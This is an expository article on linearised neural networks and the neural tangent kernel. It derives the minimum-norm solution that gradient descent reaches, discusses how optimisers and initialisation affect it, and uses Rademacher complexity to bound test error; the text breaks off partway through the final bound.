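# Minimum-norm solutions of linearised neural networks and how their norm bounds test error

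## Linearising a network around its initial weights

A linearised neural network is the first-order approximation to a neural network near its initial weights. A very wide network can stay close to this approximation throughout training, and questions about the network then become linear algebra problems, many of which can be solved exactly. For example, the length of the shortest weight change that fits the training data exactly gives a bound on the error on new data, and this bound does not depend on the number of weights.

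### Training and the random-label puzzle

A neural network is a function f(x; θ) that maps an input x, such as an image's pixel values, to an output, which is a single number in most of what follows. The vector θ holds the network's p weights. In the simplest design, each of m neurons computes a weighted sum of the input's entries and applies a fixed non-linear function, called the activation, to it. The output is a weighted sum of the neurons' results. The number m is the width of the layer. Deep networks stack several such layers.

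The training data are n inputs x₁, …, xₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ, which are the desired outputs. A loss function measures the misfit between the network's outputs f(xᵢ; θ) and the labels. In this theory it is usually the squared loss, ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)². Training starts from a random initialisation θ₀ of the weights. Gradient descent then changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The goal is a low test error, which is the error on new examples from the same source as the training data.

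Statisticians have traditionally warned against models with more weights than examples, because such models can fit noise as easily as signal. Neural networks usually have far more weights than examples and predict well anyway. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a small version of the Inception image network, with 1,649,402 weights, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR10, a benchmark with ten classes of object. Without weight decay or data augmentation, two standard guards against overfitting, the network correctly classified every training image and about 86% of the test images. When they gave every training image a random label and trained again with the same settings, the network still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but its test accuracy fell to about 10%, the level of guessing. On ImageNet, with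 more than a million images and a thousand classes, a larger network fitted 95% of the random labels.

The two CIFAR10 runs shared their architecture, number of weights and training algorithm. An explanation of good test error based only on these must make the same prediction for both runs, so it is wrong about one of them. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that if the networks were in effect limited to a simple class of functions, random labels should have produced a high training error, and they did not. The standard measures of capacity fail for this reason. Rademacher complexity, for example, measures how well, on average, functions in a class can match random plus and minus signs on the training inputs. For a class that fits random labels perfectly, it is near its maximum of 1, and the resulting bound is vacuous. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer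 network with only 2n + d weights, where d is the number of entries in an input, can reproduce any labels on n distinct inputs.

A useful measure of complexity therefore has to take the labels into account. The linearised network supplies one.

### The first-order expansion

Write δ = θ − θ₀ for the change in the weights since initialisation. The first-order Taylor expansion of the output around θ₀ is

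f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + φ(x)·δ.

The vector φ(x) holds the derivatives of the output at x with respect to each of the p weights, taken at θ₀. Its entries are called the gradient features of x. The right-hand side is the linearised network. It is linear in δ but can be as nonlinear in x as the derivatives of the original network, so it can fit data that a linear function of x cannot.

Let Φ be the n-by-p matrix whose rows are φ(x₁), …, φ(xₙ). A weight change δ shifts the linearised outputs on the training inputs by Φδ. The n-by-n kernel matrix K = ΦΦᵀ has entries φ(xᵢ)·φ(xⱼ). Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the function φ(x)·φ(x′) as the neural tangent kernel.

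The kernel measures how far training on one input affects another. A gradient step that raises the output at x′ moves the weights along φ(x′), and this changes the output at x in proportion to φ(x)·φ(x′). If the kernel is zero for a pair of inputs, a step on one leaves the other's output where it was. For the squared loss and very small steps, the vector e of training errors (outputs minus labels) in the linearised network obeys

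de/dt = −Ke.

The solution is e(t) = exp(−Kt) e(0), so every error decays to zero if K is invertible. The original network obeys the same differential equation, but its kernel matrix changes as the weights change, which makes the network hard to analyse.

### The features of a two-layer ReLU network

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, worked with a network simple enough to write all of this out:

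f(x; θ) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ σ(wᵣ·x), with r running from 1 to m.

The activation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, σ(z) = max(z, 0). Each outer weight aᵣ is +1 or −1 at random and stays fixed. The inner weight vectors wᵣ start as random Gaussian vectors. Training changes only these inner weights, so p = md.

The slope of the ReLU is 1 when its argument is positive and 0 when it is negative. At zero the slope is undefined, and the convention is to use 1. The derivative of the output with respect to wᵣ is therefore (aᵣ/√m) x if neuron r is on, meaning wᵣ·x ≥ 0, and the zero vector if it is off. So φ(x) consists of m blocks, each either a signed and scaled copy of x or all zeros. In the linearised network, the inputs that turn each neuron on are fixed at initialisation, even as its weights change.

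In the inner product of two such vectors the signs cancel, because aᵣ² = 1, which leaves

φ(x)·φ(x′) = x·x′ × (the fraction of neurons that are on for both x and x′).

This is the empirical kernel, the one that belongs to an actual finite network with its particular random weights. As m grows, the fraction approaches a probability, and geometry gives its value. Only the part of w in the plane spanned by x and x′ matters, and its direction is uniformly random. Neuron w is on for x in one half of that plane and on for x′ in another half. If the angle between the inputs is α, the two halves overlap in a wedge of angle π − α, out of a full circle of 2π. For inputs of unit length, α = arccos(x·x′), and the infinite-width kernel is

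x·x′ (π − arccos(x·x′)) / (2π).

An input paired with itself gives 1/2, since half the neurons are on. Two inputs at 60 degrees give 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and perpendicular inputs give 0. The formula no longer contains the random weights, and it does not depend on their scale, because multiplying w by a positive number does not change which neurons are on.

### Why width makes the expansion accurate

A Taylor expansion is accurate for small changes in the weights, but training has to change the outputs substantially. In *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) explained how both conditions can hold in a wide network, starting with a simple case. Their example has a single-number input x and the network (1/√m) Σᵢ vᵢ σ(wᵢx), with fixed outer weights vᵢ = ±1 and a smooth activation σ such as tanh.

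The derivative with respect to wᵢ is vᵢ σ′(wᵢx) x/√m, which is of order 1/√m. The squared length of the whole gradient is an average of m terms of order one, so the gradient has length of order one at any width. To change the output by an amount of order one, the weight change δ must therefore have length of order one. If this change is spread over all m weights, each weight moves by about 1/√m. Each then changes the output by about 1/√m × 1/√m = 1/m, and the m contributions add up to order one.

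The error of the expansion comes from the second derivatives. Each weight belongs to a different neuron, so the mixed second derivatives vanish, and the remaining ones, vᵢ σ″(wᵢx) x²/√m, are of order 1/√m. The second-order term is at most half the largest absolute second derivative multiplied by the squared length of δ, so it is also of order 1/√m. At a width of 10,000, leaving constants aside, each weight moves by about 0.01, the output moves by about 1, and the linearised network is wrong by about 0.01. Liu and colleagues proved the same scaling, up to logarithmic factors, for deep fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with smooth activations, within any fixed distance of the initial weights.

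ReLU networks need a different argument, because the second derivative of a ReLU is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it does not exist. The whole linearisation error comes from neurons that switch on or off during training. *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* (Chaudhari and Moura, 2026) counts these switches in a network with one hidden layer of m neurons, where training changes only the biases, the constants added to each neuron's weighted sum. Over a fixed training time, each bias moves by at most order 1/√m. A neuron can switch for a given input only if its sum began within that distance of zero, and for a Gaussian sum the probability of this is also of order 1/√m. So about √m neurons can switch, which is on the order of a hundred in a layer of 10,000. The change in the kernel shrinks with width at the same rate as the fraction of neurons that can switch, 1/√m.

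Jacot and colleagues first proved that as the hidden layers grow, the kernel at initialisation converges to a fixed function independent of the random draw, and that it stays constant during training. Their proof that it stays constant assumed a twice-differentiable activation, though they did not think the assumption essential. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, extended the result from functions to weights. They proved that, for the squared loss, a small enough learning rate and a limiting kernel matrix with no zero eigenvalue, the outputs of the network and its linearisation differ by at most order 1/√m throughout training.

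A wide residual network with 1,024 channels, trained on all of CIFAR10 with the squared loss, followed its linearisation closely in both loss and accuracy. In these experiments the gap between the two shrank with width and grew with the number of training examples, so "wide" means wide relative to the amount of data. The widths that proofs require are a separate question. For finite networks the empirical kernel gave better predictions than the infinite-width one, because the random draw shifts the initial kernel from its limit by order 1/√m, whereas training shifted it by something closer to 1/m.

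### Lazy training by scaling the output

Great width is one way to keep a network near its linearisation. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, named the behaviour lazy training and showed that almost any differentiable model will exhibit it under a suitable scaling. Their criterion follows from a short estimate. Let E be the size of the initial error, G the size of the gradient and H the size of the second derivatives. Removing the error takes a weight change of length about E/G. Over that distance the gradient changes by about HE/G, which as a share of the gradient itself is

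κ = E·H / G².

Training is lazy when κ is much smaller than 1. In the wide networks above, E and G are of order one and H is of order 1/√m, so κ falls as 1/√m. κ can also be made small in a model of any size if its initial output is zero. Multiplying the model's output by a large number s leaves the initial error E unchanged but multiplies H by s and G² by s², so κ falls as 1/s. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, describe the standard way to make the initial output zero, which is to pair neurons with identical inner weights and give each pair outer weights +1 and −1, so that their outputs cancel at the start.

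The choice of scaling can also remove the effect. If the factor in front of the sum is 1/m instead of 1/√m, then H and G² are both of order 1/m, so κ does not shrink as m grows. Each weight has to move by an amount of order one, however wide the network is. This is the mean-field limit, in which the kernel keeps changing during training.

Liu and colleagues argued that rescaling does not explain what Jacot's group found. Multiplying the output by s is equivalent to dividing the labels by s, which is a different training problem, and the networks in the 2018 paper start with outputs of order one. They also disputed the common explanation that the weights barely move. Each weight changes little, but the Euclidean length of δ is of order one, and the second-order term depends on that length. Their counterexample is a wide network with a non-linear function g applied to its final output. Its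 weights can follow the same path as they would without g, but its second derivatives include g″(f) times products of first derivatives. These terms do not shrink with width, so the kernel changes by order one.

The objection is right about the mechanism, but the criterion still holds, because κ is small for different reasons in wide networks and in rescaled models. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) supports the point about distance. Zhu formalised the convergence argument for two-layer tanh networks in the proof checker Lean, and found that the expected linearisation error follows from a bound on the Euclidean length of the weight change but not from a bound on the largest single weight change.

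Chizat and colleagues found that convolutional networks for image recognition did worse when forced into lazy training. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) note in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that networks in practice often operate far from the lazy limit, with internal features that adapt to the task.

### Many exact fits

In the lazy regime, fitting the training data means solving the linear system Φδ = r, where r is the vector of labels minus initial outputs. The system has n equations and p unknowns. When p exceeds n and the rows of Φ are linearly independent, it has infinitely many solutions, because any vector perpendicular to all n rows can be added to δ without changing the training outputs. For example, with a width of 10,000, inputs of 100 entries and 1,000 training examples, p is a million and the solutions form a 999,000-dimensional set.

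Weights that fit the training data exactly all give the same predictions on the training set, but their predictions can differ almost anywhere else. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that some exact fits of a linear model are useless by construction, such as one chosen to also match random labels on the test inputs. We can't tell the good fits from the bad by their training loss, which is zero for all of them, or by its curvature, which is the same at every point in a linear model with the squared loss. The remaining questions are which exact fit gradient descent reaches and why that fit should predict well.

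## The smallest parameter change that fits the labels

Gradient descent on a linearised network, started from the initial weights, converges to the smallest weight change that fits the n training examples. This minimum-norm solution and its norm both have closed forms. The norm and the network's predictions depend on the gradient features only through their inner products, so computing both requires solving one n-by-n linear system, however many weights the network has.

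### Deriving the solution

The problem is to minimise ½‖δ‖² subject to Φδ = r, where ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of the weight change and r holds the labels minus the initial outputs. The method of Lagrange multipliers attaches a number cᵢ to each of the n constraints and looks for a point where the expression

½‖δ‖² − cᵀ(Φδ − r)

has zero derivative with respect to δ. This gives δ = Φᵀc, a weighted sum of the gradient features of the training inputs. Substituting it into the constraint gives ΦΦᵀc = Kc = r, so c = K⁻¹r and the solution is

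δ* = ΦᵀK⁻¹r.

Because the objective is strictly convex and the constraints are linear, there is no other minimum. The squared length of the solution is

B² = ‖δ*‖² = rᵀK⁻¹ΦΦᵀK⁻¹r = rᵀK⁻¹r.

The derivation needs K to be invertible, which it is when the rows of Φ are linearly independent. For the infinite-width ReLU kernel, Arora and colleagues note that K is invertible if no two training inputs are parallel. If K is singular, an exact fit may not exist. For example, no weight change can fit the same input listed twice with different labels.

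Let k(x) be the vector of kernel values φ(x)·φ(xᵢ) between a new input x and the n training inputs. The fitted network predicts

f(x; θ₀) + k(x)ᵀK⁻¹r.

At a training input xᵢ, the vector k(xᵢ) is column i of K, so the correction equals rᵢ and the prediction equals the label. The formula is also well defined in the infinite-width limit, where δ* would have infinitely many entries.

### Other exact fits

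Suppose δ is another exact fit, and write v = δ − δ*. Then Φv = r − r = 0, so v is perpendicular to the gradient features of every training input. Since δ* is a sum of those features, v is perpendicular to δ* as well, and by Pythagoras

‖δ‖² = ‖δ*‖² + ‖v‖².

The extra component v lengthens the weight change and changes the prediction at a new input x by φ(x)·v. Only the part of φ(x) outside the span of the training features contributes to this product, and the squared length of that part is φ(x)·φ(x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹k(x). The prediction therefore changes by at most ‖v‖ times the length of that part, which is small when φ(x) is close to the span of the training features.

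Any exact fit is the minimum-norm solution plus a component v, and whether v makes the predictions worse depends on its direction. *Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization* (Muscarnera, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues, 2026) studies linear regression with p independent standard Gaussian features. If v points in a random direction, it adds its squared length to the expected squared test error in the limit of large n and p.

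A well-chosen v could instead lower the error. In the same model, the minimum-norm solution omits the part of the true weight vector outside the span of the training inputs, which accounts for a share 1 − n/p of the vector's squared length. Setting v equal to this part would remove the error caused by omitting it, but the training data contain no information about it. Choosing v = 0 is therefore a sensible default for Gaussian features with no preferred direction. For other features, the choice needs a separate justification, which the error bound in the next section partly provides.

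### An example with two inputs

Take the infinite-width ReLU kernel, two training inputs of unit length and an initial output of zero. K then has 1/2 on its diagonal and a value q off the diagonal, where q depends on the angle between the inputs. Solving the two equations by hand gives

- B² = 2/(½ + q) for equal labels (1, 1), and
- B² = 2/(½ − q) for opposite labels (1, −1).

At 60 degrees q is 1/6, so the squared norm is 3 for equal labels and 6 for opposite labels. The gap widens as the inputs move closer together:

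| Angle between inputs | q | B², equal labels | B², opposite labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 60° | 0.167 | 3 | 6 |
| 10° | 0.465 | 2.07 | 57.2 |
| 1° | 0.497 | 2.01 | 701 |

If the linearised network outputs 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, the weight change must have an inner product of 2 with φ(x₁) − φ(x₂). Its length is therefore at least 2 divided by the length of that difference, so it must be large when the inputs are close and their features are nearly identical. For nearby inputs, most of the difference comes from neurons that are on for one input and off for the other. The fraction of such neurons is the angle between the inputs divided by 180 degrees, so at small angles the squared norm B² grows roughly in inverse proportion to the angle. If both labels are 1, B² instead falls towards 2 as the inputs merge, which is the squared norm needed to fit a single label of 1.

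The example also shows that a less direct fit needs a larger weight change. When the inputs are 60 degrees apart and have equal labels, the input halfway between them has a kernel value of about 0.361 with each, so the minimum-norm solution predicts 3 × 0.361 ≈ 1.08 there. An exact fit that predicts 0 at this point must include a component v with a squared length of at least 10.7, which raises the total squared length from 3 to at least about 13.7. Both fits have zero training loss, but the second needs a weight change more than twice as long.

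### The norm as a property of the function

The length of δ* depends only on the fitted function and the kernel. The functions g(x) = φ(x)·w, over all weight vectors w, form the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). Several vectors w can represent the same function, and the RKHS norm of g is the length of the shortest one.

The correction that training adds to the initial network is g*(x) = φ(x)·δ* = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹r. Any w that represents g* at every input also fits the training labels, so it is at least as long as δ*. Since δ* itself represents g*, the RKHS norm of g* is exactly B. By the same reasoning, any other function in the space that fits r on the training inputs has a larger norm. Training therefore finds the function closest in RKHS norm to the initial output function among all those that fit the labels. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019) proved this for linearised networks in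 *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*. The solution is a weighted sum of kernel values at the training inputs, which is a case of the representer theorem, a standard result about kernel methods.

Two networks with the same kernel and the same initial outputs therefore have the same B and the same predictions, even if one has a thousand times as many weights. This is why a measure based on the length of a parameter vector need not depend on the number of parameters.

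The kernel has eigenfunctions, which are orthogonal functions of the input, with eigenvalues λⱼ that shrink towards zero. If g has coefficients gⱼ in these eigenfunctions, its squared RKHS norm equals the sum of gⱼ²/λⱼ, so the norm is large when g has a lot of weight on eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues. With too much of this weight, the norm is infinite and g lies outside the RKHS, although functions inside the RKHS may still approximate it well.

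### Why gradient descent finds this solution

Ordinary training does not penalise large weight changes, and the squared loss ½‖Φδ − r‖² is zero for every exact fit. Gradient descent reaches δ* because of its starting point and the directions in which it can move.

Let δₜ be the weight change after t steps of size η, starting from δ₀ = 0, and let eₜ = Φδₜ − r be the vector of training errors. The gradient of the loss is Φᵀeₜ, so

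δₜ₊₁ = δₜ − ηΦᵀeₜ.

Multiplying by Φ and subtracting r from both sides gives eₜ₊₁ = (I − ηK)eₜ, where I is the identity matrix. The errors start at −r, so after t steps they are −(I − ηK)ᵗr. The next step therefore adds ηΦᵀ(I − ηK)ᵗr to the weights. These steps form a geometric series of matrices. If K is invertible and η is less than 2 divided by its largest eigenvalue, the series converges, and

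ηΦᵀ [I + (I − ηK) + (I − ηK)² + …] r = ηΦᵀ(ηK)⁻¹r = ΦᵀK⁻¹r = δ*.

In the 60-degree example with η = 1 and equal labels, the first step adds φ(x₁) + φ(x₂), and each later step is a third of the one before. Each input's coefficient therefore converges to 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + … = 1.5, which matches K⁻¹r. With opposite labels, the first step adds φ(x₁) − φ(x₂) and each later step is two thirds of the one before, so the coefficients converge to 3 and −3. The opposite labels require a parameter change with a larger norm and also take longer to fit.

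Arora and colleagues used this calculation in a proof about a real two-layer network. They defined an auxiliary sequence of weights that starts at zero and follows gradient descent with the gradient features fixed at their initial values. This sequence moves a total distance of √(yᵀK⁻¹y), where the labels y replace r because the initial output is zero. Arora and colleagues then bounded how far the network's actual weights can be from this sequence, and the bound requires a large width.

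A shorter argument covers more algorithms. Every gradient of the training loss has the form Φᵀu for some vector u, so it lies in the span of the training features. An algorithm that starts at δ = 0 and changes δ only by adding multiples of such gradients therefore always has δ = Φᵀc for some c. If it also fits the labels exactly, then Kc = r, so δ must equal δ*. Bartlett and colleagues give this argument in terms of the optimality conditions for the constrained problem. The argument applies to gradient descent with momentum and to stochastic gradient descent, which uses only a few examples at each step.

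The argument also holds for losses other than the squared loss. Zhang, Xu and colleagues proved the result for very small steps and any smooth loss whose gradient with respect to the outputs is zero only at an exact fit. They checked this by training a network with two hidden layers of 500 neurons on four points of the curve sin(4x), once with squared errors and once with fourth powers of the errors, from the same initial weights. The two runs gave almost the same outputs at all 500 test points. The result does not extend to logistic or cross-entropy loss, the usual choices for classification, because these have no minimum at any finite weights.

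The solution gradient descent reaches also depends on where training starts. If it starts from a nonzero δ₀, the component of δ₀ perpendicular to the training features never changes, and gradient descent ends at the exact fit closest to δ₀. In a linearised network, δ is the change from the initial weights θ₀, so it starts at zero and gradient descent finds the smallest change that fits the labels. The final weight vector θ₀ + δ* can still have a large norm.

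### Ridge regression and early stopping

The minimum-norm solution is also the limit of a method that penalises length explicitly. Ridge regression minimises

½‖Φδ − r‖² + (ρ/2)‖δ‖²

for a penalty ρ > 0, and its solution is Φᵀ(K + ρI)⁻¹r. As ρ shrinks to zero, this becomes ΦᵀK⁻¹r. For this reason statisticians also call the minimum-norm solution "ridgeless" regression.

With a positive penalty ρ, ridge regression no longer fits exactly. It fits a share λ/(λ + ρ) of the component of r along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ. Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect. With very small steps, it fits a share 1 − exp(−λt) of that component by time t. Both methods fit components with large eigenvalues almost completely and leave those with small eigenvalues mostly unfitted. A stopping time t corresponds roughly to a penalty of 1/t. In the 60-degree example, equal labels lie along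 an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2/3 and opposite labels along one with eigenvalue 1/3. At time 3, gradient descent has fitted about 86% of the equal labels but only 63% of the opposite ones.

The similarity extends to actual networks. *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data* (2019) tested training methods closely related to kernel ridge regression, and they performed much like early stopping. In both cases the weight change is shorter than B. It grows throughout training and reaches B only at the exact fit. This matters when the labels are noisy, since an exact fit reproduces the noise too.

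### Other optimisers minimise other norms

Many training algorithms multiply the gradient by a matrix P before each step, usually to speed up convergence. This is called preconditioning. With a fixed, symmetric and positive definite P, the update is δₜ₊₁ = δₜ − ηPΦᵀeₜ, and in general it leaves the span of the training features. Amari, Ba and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?*, give the solution it reaches:

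PΦᵀ(ΦPΦᵀ)⁻¹r.

Gradient descent with preconditioner P finds the exact fit that minimises δᵀP⁻¹δ, where δ is the parameter change. If δ = P^½u, the preconditioned update is ordinary gradient descent on u, so it finds the shortest u that fits the labels, and ‖u‖² = δᵀP⁻¹δ. Preconditioning has the same effect as replacing the kernel φ(x)·φ(x′) with φ(x)ᵀPφ(x′).

For example, suppose a model has two weights and a single training example with features (1, 1), and its output has to rise by 2. Gradient descent changes the weights by (1, 1). If P triples the steps of the first weight, the change is (1.5, 0.5) instead. This is longer than (1, 1) in the Euclidean norm, but shorter in a norm that gives the first weight's squared change a third of the weight it gives the second's.

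Some preconditioners leave the solution unchanged. Amari and colleagues point out that a matrix P built from the training features, such as (ΦᵀΦ + ρI)⁻¹, keeps every step in the span of those features. So does the full-matrix version of Adagrad, an optimiser that rescales steps using past gradients. *To Each Optimizer a Norm, To Each Norm its Generalization* (2020) extends this to the full-matrix version of Adam, the most common optimiser for neural networks. But in practice Adam rescales each weight separately, which takes its steps out of the span. Projecting any exact fit back onto the span removes v and so recovers δ*.

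*Dual Space Preconditioning for Gradient Descent in the Overparameterized Regime* (Ghane, Akhtiamov and Hassibi, 2026) extends the analysis to updates that transform the gradient non-linearly. Gradient clipping, which shortens gradients above a certain length, still leads to the minimum-norm solution because it changes only the length of each step. This also holds when each step uses a random batch of examples. For a simplified version of Adam, the final weights depend on the step size, so they cannot be described as minimising one fixed norm. But under the paper's conditions, the total weight change is at most a constant multiple of the change under gradient descent.

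Minimising a norm other than the Euclidean one can give lower test error. Amari and colleagues calculated the test error of preconditioned linear regression exactly, in the limit where p and n grow in proportion. They compared gradient descent with natural gradient descent, in which the preconditioner P is the inverse of the covariance matrix of the features over the whole data distribution. Natural gradient descent minimises the average squared output of the fitted function. Of the preconditioners they considered, it gives the lowest error from label noise, and it also does better than gradient descent when the signal lies mostly in directions where the features vary little. Gradient descent does better when the labels are clean and the signal is spread evenly over the features.

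### What a nonzero initial output adds

The initial outputs enter these formulas through r. They are usually of order one, and training has to cancel them on the training inputs as well as fit the labels. Write f₀ for the initial output function and f₀(X) for its values on the training inputs. Substituting r = y − f₀(X) into the prediction formula and rearranging gives

k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y + [f₀(x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹f₀(X)].

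The expression before the bracket is what a network with the same kernel and an initial output of zero would learn. The bracket is the error in learning f₀ from its values on the training inputs. This error is zero on the training set, so it does not affect the training loss, but at other inputs it leaves part of the random initial function in the network's output.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues proved that this remnant increases the expected test error. If the initial function averages to zero over random draws and the kernel is fixed, the expected squared error equals the error of the network whose initial output is zero plus the average square of the bracket. The same result holds at any width for the linearised version of the two-layer network used by Arora's group, because flipping the signs of all the outer weights turns f₀ into −f₀ without changing the kernel, so the cross terms cancel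 on average.

The initial output also increases the norm. The average of rᵀK⁻¹r is yᵀK⁻¹y plus the average of f₀(X)ᵀK⁻¹f₀(X). This extra term doesn't depend on the labels. For the two inputs at 60 degrees, with inner weights drawn from a standard Gaussian, it is about 1.8, so the average squared norm rises from 3 to 4.8 for equal labels and from 6 to 7.8 for opposite ones.

One remedy is to start with small weights. Arora and colleagues do this in their proof, since shrinking the inner weights of their ReLU network shrinks its output but doesn't change the kernel. The network must then be wider, because a weight change of the same size switches more neurons on or off when the weights start closer to zero. In a network that trains all its layers, small weights also shrink the kernel and slow down training.

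Antisymmetric initialisation, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues proposed, avoids this problem. It uses two copies of the network with the same initial weights and takes the difference of their outputs:

(1/√2) f(x; θ) − (1/√2) f(x; θ′), with θ = θ′ = θ₀ at the start.

The initial output is exactly zero. The gradient features are φ(x)/√2 for one copy and −φ(x)/√2 for the other, so their inner product with the features of x′ is ½φ(x)·φ(x′) + ½φ(x)·φ(x′), which equals the original kernel φ(x)·φ(x′). The copies move apart during training because their gradients have opposite signs.

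Copying the whole network is essential in deep networks. The "doubling trick", which pairs neurons with opposite outer weights, duplicates only the last hidden layer. The lower layers then feed both halves equally, so their gradients cancel and they contribute nothing to the kernel at initialisation, while the contribution of the last two layers doubles.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained a network with 100,000 hidden neurons on 400 examples of Boston house prices and tested it on 106 more. The decomposition above closely predicted the outputs of the ordinary network, and the antisymmetric version had a much lower test error. The initial weights were five times the usual scale, which exaggerates the benefit. The method also sped up training and improved test accuracy for a deeper network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits with cross-entropy loss and Adam, although the theory does not cover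 that case.

In *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, Chen, Li and Lin (2024) showed that the effect is present throughout training. Stopping at any time gives the same error as starting from zero and learning the target minus f₀. In the infinite-width limit, f₀ is a random function too rough to have a finite RKHS norm when the inputs have two or more dimensions. Subtracting it makes even a smooth target hard to learn. For inputs spread evenly over a d-dimensional sphere, they proved that the expected squared error falls no faster than n^(−3/(d+3)), up to a constant, if training time grows with n. With d = 10, halving an error that falls at this rate takes about 20 times as much data. Antisymmetric initialisation removes this limit because it makes the network start from zero.

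Chen and colleagues also estimated the smoothness of the target functions in three image datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR10, and found them far smoother than f₀. The theory therefore predicts that standard initialisation will seriously harm performance on these datasets. In practice, networks with standard initialisation do well on them. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the neural tangent kernel does not fully explain the networks' performance.

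A nonzero starting function can also help. If f₀ is close to the target, r is small and so is B. Zhang, Xu and colleagues suggest that a starting function learned from related tasks could reduce the test error in this way. Without such a function, they recommend starting from zero.

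## From the norm of the solution to a bound on test error

The minimum-norm solution lies in a ball of radius B around the initial weights. If B is small, linearised networks with weights in this ball cannot match random signs well, and a standard theorem of statistical learning theory then gives a bound on test error. For the infinite-width ReLU kernel and inputs of unit length, the main term of the bound is √(2rᵀK⁻¹r/n). Arora and colleagues derived it for two-layer networks, and the proof for the linearised network needs only the core of their argument.

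### Rademacher complexity and the standard theorem

We assume the loss takes values between 0 and 1. A function's training loss is its average loss on the n training examples, and its test loss is its expected loss on a new example from the same distribution. If the function is chosen before the data are drawn, its training loss is an average of n independent values, each with expected value equal to the test loss, so the two losses typically differ by about 1/√n. This reasoning fails for a trained network because training selects the function to make the training loss small, and a function that fits the data exactly has zero training loss whatever its test loss is.

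The usual remedy is to choose a class F of functions in advance, large enough to contain the trained one, and to bound the largest gap between test and training loss anywhere in F. Rademacher complexity measures how large that gap can be. Let ε₁, …, εₙ be independent random signs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The complexity of F on the training inputs is

Rad(F) = (1/n) E [ max over f in F of Σᵢ εᵢ f(xᵢ) ],

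where E is the average over the signs. A class with only one function has complexity 0, because its signed sum averages to zero.

Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, proved general bounds on test loss in terms of this quantity, building on work by Koltchinskii, Panchenko and others. Their definition uses 2/n instead of 1/n and takes the absolute value of the sum, which doubles the complexity of any class that contains −f whenever it contains f. Constants therefore differ between papers.

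The version that Arora and colleagues use requires a 1-Lipschitz loss, which means that a change in the output changes the loss by at most the same amount. With probability at least 1 − τ over the draw of the training set, every f in F satisfies

test loss ≤ training loss + 2 Rad(F) + 3√(ln(2/τ)/(2n)).

The proof compares the training set with a second, hypothetical sample of n examples, whose average loss is used in place of the test loss. Both samples come from the same distribution, so swapping the i-th example of one with the i-th of the other makes no difference on average. Random swaps introduce the random signs, and each sample contributes one complexity term, which gives the factor of 2. These terms measure the complexity of the losses, which a contraction lemma due to Ledoux and Talagrand bounds by the complexity of the functions when the loss is 1-Lipschitz. The last term of the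 theorem accounts for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative training set. Replacing one training example changes the largest gap between test and training loss by at most 1/n, so by McDiarmid's inequality this gap is close to its mean with high probability.

One suitable loss is the absolute error capped at 1. For labels of ±1, Arora and colleagues use the ramp loss, which is 1 when the output has the wrong sign, 0 when y·f(x) is at least 1, and 1 − y·f(x) in between. The ramp loss is Lipschitz, unlike the error count, which jumps between 0 and 1 when the output changes sign. It is also never smaller than the error count, so a bound on the expected ramp loss also bounds the probability of misclassifying a new example. An exact fit has y·f(x) = 1 on every training example, so its ramp loss on the training set is zero.

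### The complexity of a ball of weight changes

Let F contain the functions f(x; θ₀) + φ(x)·δ for all weight changes δ of length at most R. For a given set of signs, the sum in the definition is

Σᵢ εᵢ f(xᵢ; θ₀) + δ·Φᵀε, where Φᵀε = Σᵢ εᵢ φ(xᵢ).

The initial outputs do not depend on δ, so they do not affect which δ gives the maximum, and their signed sum averages to zero. Adding a fixed initial function therefore leaves the complexity unchanged, however large that function is. (Bartlett and Mendelson's definition takes an absolute value, and with it the initial function can add a term of order 1/√n.) The initial function still affects the final bound through r.

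By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, δ·Φᵀε is at most R‖Φᵀε‖, and it reaches this value when δ has length R and points along Φᵀε. So Rad(F) is exactly R/n times the average length of Φᵀε. By Jensen's inequality, an average length is at most the square root of the average squared length, which is easy to compute:

E‖Φᵀε‖² = Σᵢⱼ E[εᵢεⱼ] Kᵢⱼ = Σᵢ Kᵢᵢ = trace K.

The product εᵢεⱼ averages to zero when i and j differ, and it always equals 1 when they are the same, so only the diagonal of K survives. The result is

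Rad(F) ≤ R√(trace K)/n.

The Jensen step loosens the bound only slightly. For the two inputs at 60 degrees in the earlier example, Φᵀε has length 1.155 when the signs agree and 0.816 when they differ, so its average length is 0.986, compared with √(trace K) = 1. The gap is largest when the two inputs coincide, where the average length is 0.707 and √(trace K) is still 1. By the Khintchine–Kahane inequality, the ratio of average length to √(trace K) is at least 1/√2 for any set of features.

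Bartlett and Mendelson proved the same bound for kernel methods in general, with support vector machines as one example, sixteen years before the neural tangent kernel was named. The labels and the similarities between different inputs affect the bound only through the radius, which has to be large enough for the ball to contain the trained network.

For the infinite-width ReLU kernel and inputs of unit length, every diagonal entry is 1/2, so trace K = n/2 and the complexity is at most R/√(2n). The training loss of the minimum-norm solution is zero. Doubling the complexity and setting R = B gives the main term,

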